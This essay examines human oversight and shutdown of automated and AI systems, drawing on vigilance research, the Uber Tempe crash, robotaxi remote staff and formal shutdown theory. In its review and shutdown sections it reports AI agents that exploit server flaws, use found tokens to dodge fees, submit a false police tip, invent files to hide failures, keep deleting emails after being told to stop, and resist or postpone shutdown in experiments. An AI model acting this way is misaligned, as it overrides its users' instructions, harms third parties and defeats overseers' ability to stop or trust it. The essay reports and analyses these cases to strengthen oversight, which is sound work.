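Designers can shorten the time a person needs to intervene. An alarm helps the person notice a problem sooner, a clear display helps them understand it, and a stop button within reach helps them respond faster. Designers can also extend the time available, as Railway did when it gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion.

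### Vigilance, awareness and practice

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines became more likely to miss signals as their shift went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that jumped round a blank clock face once a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice as far as usual, and the volunteer had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more in each later half-hour.

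In that experiment, one jump in 150 was a signal. Dangerous actions by an agent are probably much rarer, which makes it harder to stay alert for them. But a command that deletes a database is easier to recognise than a slightly longer jump, provided the person monitoring is reading the screen.

A monitor may immediately notice a problem but still not know what is going on. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in and around a system, what it means, and what is likely to happen next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people lose this awareness when they stop doing a task and only receive information about it. For example, a developer who watched an agent write a database script, instead of writing it themselves, may have to read it from the beginning to learn which tables it changes, which uses up part of the time budget.

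In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make it harder for people to monitor a system and take over from it. In the industrial plants she was writing about, computers did the routine work and left people whatever the designers couldn't automate, including taking over in an emergency. Operators no longer got regular practice at running the plant by hand, but they needed more skill than before because they had to take over when it was behaving abnormally. The designers had automated the work because a computer could do it better, but they expected a person to judge whether the computer was doing it correctly.

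Bainbridge thought alarms could help people notice trouble, but asked who would notice when the alarms stopped working. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators experience the fewest failures. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator.

A more reliable system gives its operator less practice at handling emergencies, which can cancel much of the benefit. If an upgrade cuts emergencies from 100 a year to 10, but the share that the operator fails to catch rises from 5% to 40%, accidents fall only from five a year to four.

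### How long drivers take to resume control

Some of the best measurements of takeover come from driving simulators. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride at 70 mph in a simulated self-driving car that occasionally prompted them to take back control. There was no emergency, so they could take as long as they liked. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading.

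This spread matters more than the median. If a car gave its drivers 4.6 seconds to take over, that would be too little time for half of those who had been watching the road and more than half of those who had been reading.

In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated driving. Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning was a sound or a vibration instead of only a light. They took over later when they were using a handheld device or doing a task that took their eyes off the road.

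Drivers can take over quickly and still drive poorly. When Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they resumed control, so drivers have their hands on the wheel well before they are fully in control.

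Drivers probably perform better in these experiments than they would on the road. Participants in a simulator expect something to happen, and in most of these studies a warning alerted them, so they didn't have to notice the problem themselves.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds:

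| Time before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Detected Herzberg | Was looking down towards her phone |
| 6 to 1.2 seconds | Kept changing its classification of her and predicted her path wrongly | Was still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Identified a bicycle moving into the car's path | Was still looking down |
| About 1 second | Had not braked hard | Looked up at the road |
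| 0.02 seconds | Was still driving at 39 mph | Began to steer left |

KJZZ's *Preliminary Report* (2018) takes the six-second figure from the investigators' preliminary findings. At 39 mph, the Volvo had to start braking about 1.45 seconds before impact to stop in time, assuming it braked as hard as the car in the earlier example. That left a time budget of at most four and a half seconds.

The operator looked up so late that, even with immediate full braking, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 22 mph. The software also detected the danger too late, 1.2 seconds before the crash. By then, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the car could no longer brake safely to avoid her. Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it also stopped using her earlier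 positions to predict where she was going.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. Uber's software also held back hard braking for a second after it detected an emergency, to keep the car from braking at false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to act, but hadn't designed the software to alert her to the emergency. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its own braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the simulations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

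The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The police had concluded that she was watching a television programme. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly, and doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

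NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that the operator had been on the road for only about 19 minutes, so a decline in vigilance like the one in Mackworth's experiment can't be the main explanation for the operator's lapse. Complacency built up over many uneventful trips fits better. Uber had also made a lapse more likely to go unnoticed by cutting the number of people in each test car from two to one.

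Uber's rules banned phones at the wheel, and managers were supposed to spot-check footage from in-car cameras. But IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber couldn't give investigators any record of when it had checked for phones. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and brought no charges against Uber.

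### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and remote staff help the vehicles when necessary. In February 2026, Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, had about 70 such staff on duty at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Chinese regulators long required about one for every three, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, but have since relaxed the rule.

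According to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, Waymo's staff respond when a car requests help, and the car can reject their advice. Waymo doesn't ask them to watch 43 cars at once, which nobody could do. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane, but Waymo says they have done so only in training.

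This arrangement relies on the car to detect when it is unsure. If it does, and can wait safely, the person has as long to respond as the car can stay where it is, instead of a few seconds. Network delay matters much less when the car is stopped than when it is moving. Waymo reported typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from abroad. At 20 metres per second, a car would travel 10 metres while a picture went to an overseas centre and an answer came back.

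Remote support is weak when the car's software makes a mistake without registering uncertainty, because it then doesn't alert the staff. Remote staff would not have saved Elaine Herzberg, because Uber's software detected no emergency until 1.2 seconds before the crash.

A small staff can support a fleet of self-driving cars only if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at the affected junctions at once. Some waited for a response, which added to the congestion.

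Companies differ in how much they let remote staff do. *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene* (Hawkins) reports that Tesla is the only company that says it lets remote staff control the vehicle. Someone driving a moving car from an office has the same few seconds as a driver in the car to notice a problem, understand it and act, but loses some of that time to network delay and has only the cameras to rely on.

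In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked Waymo, Tesla and five other companies 14 questions. Their network delays varied, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) takes this as a sign that each company decides for itself how much delay is dangerous. None of the seven disclosed how often its staff intervene.

Without that number, the ratio of staff to vehicles is only weak evidence about safety. Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour that a staff member is on duty. At an assumed two minutes per request, staff would be busy for about seven minutes an hour if one ride in ten needed help, and couldn't keep up if every ride did. The ratio therefore rules out constant help, but staff could still be either rarely needed or stretched at busy times.

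### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents put ordinary users in the position of Bainbridge's plant operators. A user wants the agent to finish a job but is also supposed to check that it does the job safely. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that users' own skills decline while they oversee the agent, because it does the work that would have kept those skills sharp.

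The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approval, and a tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If training rewards such summaries, the next version of the model will produce more of them, and users will find even less to make them stop and think. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to overlook. The paper cites experiments in which agents hid their failures by inventing files or replacing sources they couldn't find. A monitor who relies on the agent's own reports could miss the first sign of trouble.

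Each link in this loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and don't show that it has happened. Much of their evidence for the loss of skill comes from activities other than overseeing agents. For example, one study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite developers who describe supervising agents as tedious. The argument most needs a study that follows the same people for months as they oversee agents and measures how many errors they catch.

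Anthropic found in its records of Claude Code use that experienced users interrupt the agent more than new users do, even though they also let more actions through automatically. This is partial evidence against the idea that overseeing an agent simply makes people passive, since that would lead them to interrupt less as they gained experience.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. People also interrupt an agent because it is slow, has misunderstood the task or is writing code in a style they dislike. Someone who has switched off approval prompts can't refuse an action when the agent proposes it, so they may interrupt the agent where they would otherwise have refused. People who find agents easy to supervise may also be more likely to keep using them, which would make experienced users look better even if nobody improved.

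Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to track as they happen. The usage records give the objection some support, since people have evidently changed how they supervise. The records don't measure the slower loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, which could take years to appear. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is evidence against the objection, since the testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but it covered only approvals within single sessions.

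Anthropic doubts that human monitoring will be enough. Monitoring works only if users have the technical knowledge and attention to notice when an agent is going off course, and noticing gets harder as agents write more complicated commands.

Running several agents at once makes monitoring even harder. Suppose a developer supervises five agents, watching each in turn for ten seconds. Each agent then goes unwatched for 40 of every 50 seconds. A harmful action that takes nine seconds, like the deletion at PocketOS, would begin and end unseen 62% of the time. In many of the remaining cases, the developer would see only its last few seconds.

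Some of the paper's remedies build on Bainbridge's. Organisations could have people regularly do the work without an agent, so that they keep the knowledge they need to judge the agent's work. Users could write down their own decision before they see the agent's, so that the agent's answer influences them less. An agent could also finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the user can see how they fit.

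Other remedies don't rely on people noticing their own tiredness. Employers can enforce breaks, rotate staff, plant known errors to see whether anyone catches them, and assign oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval. They can also track whether reviewers spend less and less time on each decision while still approving nearly everything. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. They also note that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. Nobody has yet tested the full set of remedies on people who supervise agents.

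### Review after the event

If nobody can watch an agent as it works, people can still review the record later. This is too late to prevent the first harm, unless the harm is slow or reversible, but it can prevent a repeat.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the website contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention other forms.

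Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It then shut down the automated test and, by the police's account, told them on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Detectives might have begun to act on the tip within days if they had taken it seriously, so a review that took ten weeks could not have prevented the harm. The police website's filter prevented it by marking the tip as spam, so the tip never reached the staff who assess them.

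The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude had:

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website;
- got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
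- used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web-browsing tool.

In the first group, Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool on a university's website but couldn't reach it. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and used the flaw to run commands. In the third group, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a statistics project for an Anthropic researcher. A state agency charged a fee for queries to its database, but the model used a token it found in the agency's public dashboard to run its queries for free.

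Anthropic attributes most of these incidents to persistence, in which the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The false tip seems to have been different, since Claude faced no obstacle and was apparently just producing an example. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but it may have missed others, because an event as small as one form submission is hard to find.

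Random sampling is unlikely to catch a mistake that happens only once. A reviewer who reads 1% of transcripts has a 1% chance of seeing it, and the same kind of mistake would have to occur in 69 separate runs for the chance of seeing it at least once to reach 50%. Reading everything isn't practical for people either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's records for break-ins during evaluations, in which a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer reading. At one a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them, so Anthropic gave the job to Claude.

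Review after the event therefore increasingly depends on automated monitors, and Anthropic is trying to make them fast enough to stop an action as it happens. In tests, tools it has built blocked all of the disclosed cases. It has also turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for credible outsiders to verify AI systems. In this case, the police learned where the tip had come from only because Anthropic told them.

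## Stopping a system: interruption, shutdown and safe states

A person who notices that an AI system is going wrong still needs a way to stop it. Stopping can mean several things, and each of them leaves something running:

| Kind of stop | What stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing an agent | New actions, until someone resumes the task | Requests the agent has already sent |
| Interrupting a task | That task, for good | The agent's other tasks |
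| Cutting power | Every program on the machine | Copies on other machines |
| Withdrawing a model from service | New output from the model, for all its users | Programs that relied on the model, and copies outside the developer's control |

Pausing an agent keeps the record of its work, so someone can inspect that record and let the agent continue. Cutting power stops programs before they can finish saving files, and it may destroy the logs needed to explain the problem. Stopping a system does not undo what it has already done, such as placing an order.

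Withdrawing a model also affects people who were using it harmlessly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, three days after Fable 5's public release. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block a known way around its safeguards.

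A pause can cover only some uses of a model. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached a critical level of hacking ability. It paused the internal uses of Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and development continued.

### The five premises

A shutdown procedure prevents a harm if:

- someone decides to stop the system in time;
- that person has the authority to stop it;
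- the command reaches every running copy;
- the system does not prevent the shutdown;
- the stopped state is safe.

If each premise held in 95% of emergencies, independently of the others, the procedure would work in about 77% of them.

Machinery standards don't let manufacturers rely on such a procedure alone. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override the machine's other functions. But it allows the emergency stop only as a supplement to guards and other safeguards. Unlike a guard, a stop button helps only if someone notices the danger and presses the button in time.

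People may not press a stop button even when the danger is obvious. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and no one pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, perhaps because of the campaign or because people remembered the death.

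### Deciding in time

When Knight Capital's trading system went wrong in 2012, staff tried to find the fault before stopping the system. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* records that the system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second.

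Millions of trades from 212 orders were clearly an error, even to someone who didn't understand the fault. But Knight had no procedure for staff to follow in such an emergency, so its technology team looked for the cause while trading continued. The SEC (2013) also found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards to limit its market risks.

It can make sense to stop a system well before staff are sure that a fault is real, and staff who wait for certainty will usually stop it too late. As a rough example, suppose a needless halt would have cost Knight $1 million, while each minute of a real fault cost $10 million. Taking one more minute to investigate would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a real fault was below about one in eleven.

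An organisation can decide in advance when to stop a system by setting a level at which it must halt. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that stock exchanges set their trading halts in advance, when everyone is calm. Knight could have compared the number of orders coming in with the number of trades going out, and halted when the two diverged. The level must also be well chosen, as China's regulator found in 2016 when its trading halts gave investors a reason to sell faster.

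### The authority to stop

The person who sees a danger may have no right to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control (whether anyone can monitor, limit or stop a system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so). They want every organisation that builds or uses advanced AI to say publicly who can stop a system themselves, rather than only recommend that someone else stop it.

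Other industries differ on who may stop a system. Before a rocket launch, the controller asks each station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker can pull a cord that stops production, and nobody may punish them for it. In California's oil refineries, any employee can recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. The stricter rule makes sense for refineries, because an abrupt shutdown can release toxic gas or cause an explosion, while stopping an assembly line only costs money. An organisation can let more people stop an AI agent if it first makes stopping safe.

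Formal authority is of little use if nobody dares to exercise it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had expressed concern about it for years, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask organisations for evidence as well as a policy: a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can check (such as how many decisions changed after a challenge), and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. As far as they can see, no leading AI laboratory has described who outside the company can stop anything. Their proposal draws on fifty older mechanisms, from referees to bank supervision, but they accept that this doesn't prove it will work for AI.

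Perez tried to measure how often a lack of authority prevents a stop, using 1,213 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them (80%). In the other 241, companies, regulators, courts and service providers stopped it in 209 cases, and mechanisms built into the system did so in 32. Perez judged that a stop was possible in principle in 632 of the unstopped cases, but that something needed for it was missing. In 506 of these, it was legal or institutional authority.

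The pattern reverses for AI systems that act on their own. In 30 of 35 such cases, the missing element was a technical means of stopping the system, and in the other 5 it was authority. Most of those 30 cases involved vehicles and robots, so they are weak evidence about software agents. Perez also counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as gaps in the law, which raises the share of all cases attributed to missing authority. Two language models did most of the classification, and they agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible.

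A system must also be able to verify who has the authority to stop it. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed their display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

### Reaching every running copy

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta AI, was using an agent called OpenClaw, which ran on her Mac mini desktop computer and had access to her email. She had told it to confirm with her before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost this instruction when its program condensed a long conversation to save space.

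Yue saw on her phone that the agent was running commands to delete her emails. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ran to the computer. A screenshot in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows her telling the agent afterwards that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

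Yue's messages went to the agent as more text for the model to respond to, so they worked only if the model acted on them. Ending the processes did not depend on the model's response. She could have stopped the agent from her phone if its program had offered a separate stop command that bypassed the model. Revoking the agent's access to her email account, which people can often do from any device, would probably have worked too.

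Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control these places. If the model's provider cuts the agent off, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the user cuts off one tool, the agent may try another. In a survey of forty laws, standards and company policies, Perez found none that provides for halting an agent at several of these places at once.

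Large numbers of agents make the problem worse. Suppose an operator sends a stop command to 1,200 agents, about as many as exchanged messages in the OpenAI incident, and each agent has a 99.9% chance of receiving it. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one agent keeps running is about 70%.

It can be safer to make agents stop unless someone keeps renewing their permission. Britain's railways used a similar principle in the nineteenth century. Crews clipped small explosives to the rail to warn the next train of an obstruction, and a driver who heard one go off had to treat the lack of any further signal as a danger signal. An agent could likewise hold an access key that expires after ten minutes. If the operator stopped issuing new keys, every copy of the agent would lose its access within ten minutes, even copies the operator didn't know about.

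Such copies may be common. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, although they call the figure rough because a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey. They recommend giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date. However, an agent whose key has expired can carry on if it has obtained other credentials, and a fault in the server that renews the keys would stop every agent at once, whether or not that was safe.

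### The off-switch game

External controls become less reliable as agents get better at evading them, so it also matters whether an agent has a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent can have such a reason if it is uncertain about what people want.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot wants what is best for the owner but doesn't know which case it is in. It has three options:

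- Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Defer to the owner, who allows the action if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because the owner's decision gives the robot information it lacks. A robot that disabled its off switch would lose that information and do worse by its own standards.

If the owner judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the expected value of deferring is 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*. Deferring is therefore better than switching off even if the owner is fairly unreliable, as long as *e* is below about 0.43.

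The result depends heavily on how unsure the robot is. The same payoffs give very different answers if the robot thinks the action is more likely to be good:

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is best if the judge's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
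| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better than acting |

A robot that is 99% sure will ignore any owner who errs more than 2% of the time. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified. But people most need an off switch when a system is confident and wrong, and in the game a confident system has the least reason to defer.

Ryan Carey made a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). The robot learns from a shutdown command only if its designers have correctly described the range of things people might want. If they make a mistake in that description, the robot may learn nothing useful from the command and so have no reason to obey it, even though shutdown is supposed to protect against this kind of programming error.

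The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) questions two further assumptions. The first is that an agent values learning more before it acts, which isn't true under every theory of rational choice. The second is that the person's decision will reveal what they really want, which even an agent that values learning may doubt. A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to guarantee that a trained model has the robot's goal of doing what is best for its owner.

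Without that goal, an agent may have a reason to resist shutdown. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if it keeps running will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Five of the conditions are fairly standard assumptions about rational choice. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

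Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. A request can likewise change an agent's preference, either because the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, or because the agent cares about respecting it. Thornley's conclusion would then apply only to agents that are badly mistaken about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

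The disagreement is then about how likely such agents are, which neither the theorem nor the reply can settle. Thorstad thinks an agent that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is plausible, but a shutdown procedure also has to work against agents that would cause lesser harms, and such an agent need only be confident that its task matters more than the request to shut down.

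Another approach is to train agents not to favor longer or shorter runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) did this in small grid games where an agent collects coins and can press a button that changes the length of the game. The trained agents chose at random between a short game and a long one, and played well in either. Thorstad objects that the training makes agents less useful, because an agent that often chooses the short game misses coins it could have collected in the long one.

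### Models that resist shutdown

Experiments since 2025 have found that some models keep working after someone tells them to shut down. In the best-known study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of thirteen models did so in 88% to 95% of runs, according to Thorstad. The three were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025.

When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others cut its rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to let the shutdown happen. However, Perez notes that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

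Rates in newer studies depend greatly on the test, so a model's rate in one study is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. *SurvAIval* (2026) found self-preserving behaviour in 26.4% of 6,944 simulated conversations, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted seven models during ordinary programming and computing work, and they failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was at most 1.1% on any set.

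Biyani and colleagues gave the models a way to check whether a request really came from the operator. They also ran tests without this check, including some in which the request to stop was hidden in a file the agent was reading, so that the agent should have ignored it. On one set of tasks, five of the models did as follows:

| Model | Failed to stop for a real request, with the check | Failed to stop for a real request, without the check | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request, without the check |
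|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, a model that readily obeys its operator also tends to obey an impostor, so an attacker could halt a company's agents by posing as the operator. The check reduced failures to stop in most models, but it came with an explicit list of options that included stopping, and these clearer options may explain part of the improvement.

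Researchers disagree about what these results mean. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. It warns that in some scenarios the only way for a model to achieve its goal was harmful, so the model may have been solving the problem it was given instead of protecting itself. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues didn't test a situation in which carrying on would have caused significant harm.

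The reasons models gave Biyani and colleagues mostly fit these more modest explanations. Many models gave as reasons that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. One model treated a warning about its budget as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the tests based on real developers' sessions, 18.5% of the failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose to postpone. However, stated reasons are weak evidence of what causes a model's behaviour, and many models gave none.

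Suspicion can't explain every failure, because 60.8% of failures in those sessions came after the model had checked the request and received confirmation that it was genuine. The motive also matters less to an operator than the result, since an agent that keeps working to finish its task can do as much damage as one that does so to preserve itself.

An agent's motive matters more for predicting what it will do when a stop doesn't depend on its consent. A model's output has no effect until a program carries it out, so an operator can usually halt an agent by stopping the program or revoking its credentials. An agent that only wants to finish its current step probably won't try to get around this, but one determined to reach its goal may look for another way to do so, as OpenAI's agents did after staff had rebuilt the package server.

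Outside tests, systems have rarely resisted being stopped. Perez found only two cases among the 1,213 incidents, one of them a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022. But the records end in May 2026, before the OpenAI incident, and few of them involve agents.

### A safe stopped state

The Waymo robotaxis that held up traffic during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 were working as designed. They treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes waited for remote staff to confirm that they could go. One car waiting for help delays a few drivers, but many waiting at once can obstruct a city's streets when emergency vehicles most need them. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

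Stopping a system can also remove something that keeps it safe. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Too few hand brakes were set to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people. Regulators then introduced new rules for securing stopped trains.

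Engineers therefore ask what kind of stop a machine can survive. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three:

- category 0 cuts the power immediately;
- category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power;
- category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0, which cuts the power immediately, or category 1, which uses power to bring the machine to a stop and then cuts it. Category 1 is safer for a heavy spinning blade if the motor can brake it, because with category 0 the blade would be left to slow down by itself.

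Sometimes the safest response is to keep going for a while. If a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm between stations, the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. But the delay can be dangerous if nobody explains it. In 2013, passengers on a London Underground train pulled the alarm when smoke filled their carriage. They saw little sign of a response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

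EU law will require high-risk AI systems to have a stop function that brings them to a safe state, but Perez points out that the law doesn't define a safe state. For a software agent, what counts as safe depends on the task. An agent that only reads files can stop safely at any moment. An agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. Databases can prevent this by grouping changes into transactions, so that a sudden stop cancels every change in an unfinished group. Sent emails and payments can't be cancelled this way, so someone needs a list of what the agent has already sent.

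A controlled stop also takes time, and if the agent carries it out, a misbehaving agent has longer to do damage. But revoking the agent's credentials immediately may leave its work half finished. The operator can avoid choosing between these risks by having a separate program block the agent's new actions, then finish or reverse the ones already under way. The developers have to write and test that program before an emergency, while they have time to find out which half-finished states are dangerous.

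## Combining controls, and deciding which prevails

Any single control can fail, so organisations usually combine several, which is called defence in depth. An agent might work inside a sandbox with a list of permitted commands, while an automated reviewer checks any action the list doesn't cover. How much this helps depends on whether the controls tend to fail on the same actions, and on what happens when one allows an action that another blocks.

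### When miss rates multiply

If two controls miss harmful actions independently, the share that gets past both is the product of their miss rates, so two controls that each miss 10% would together miss 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. But if the same conditions defeated all ten, they would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

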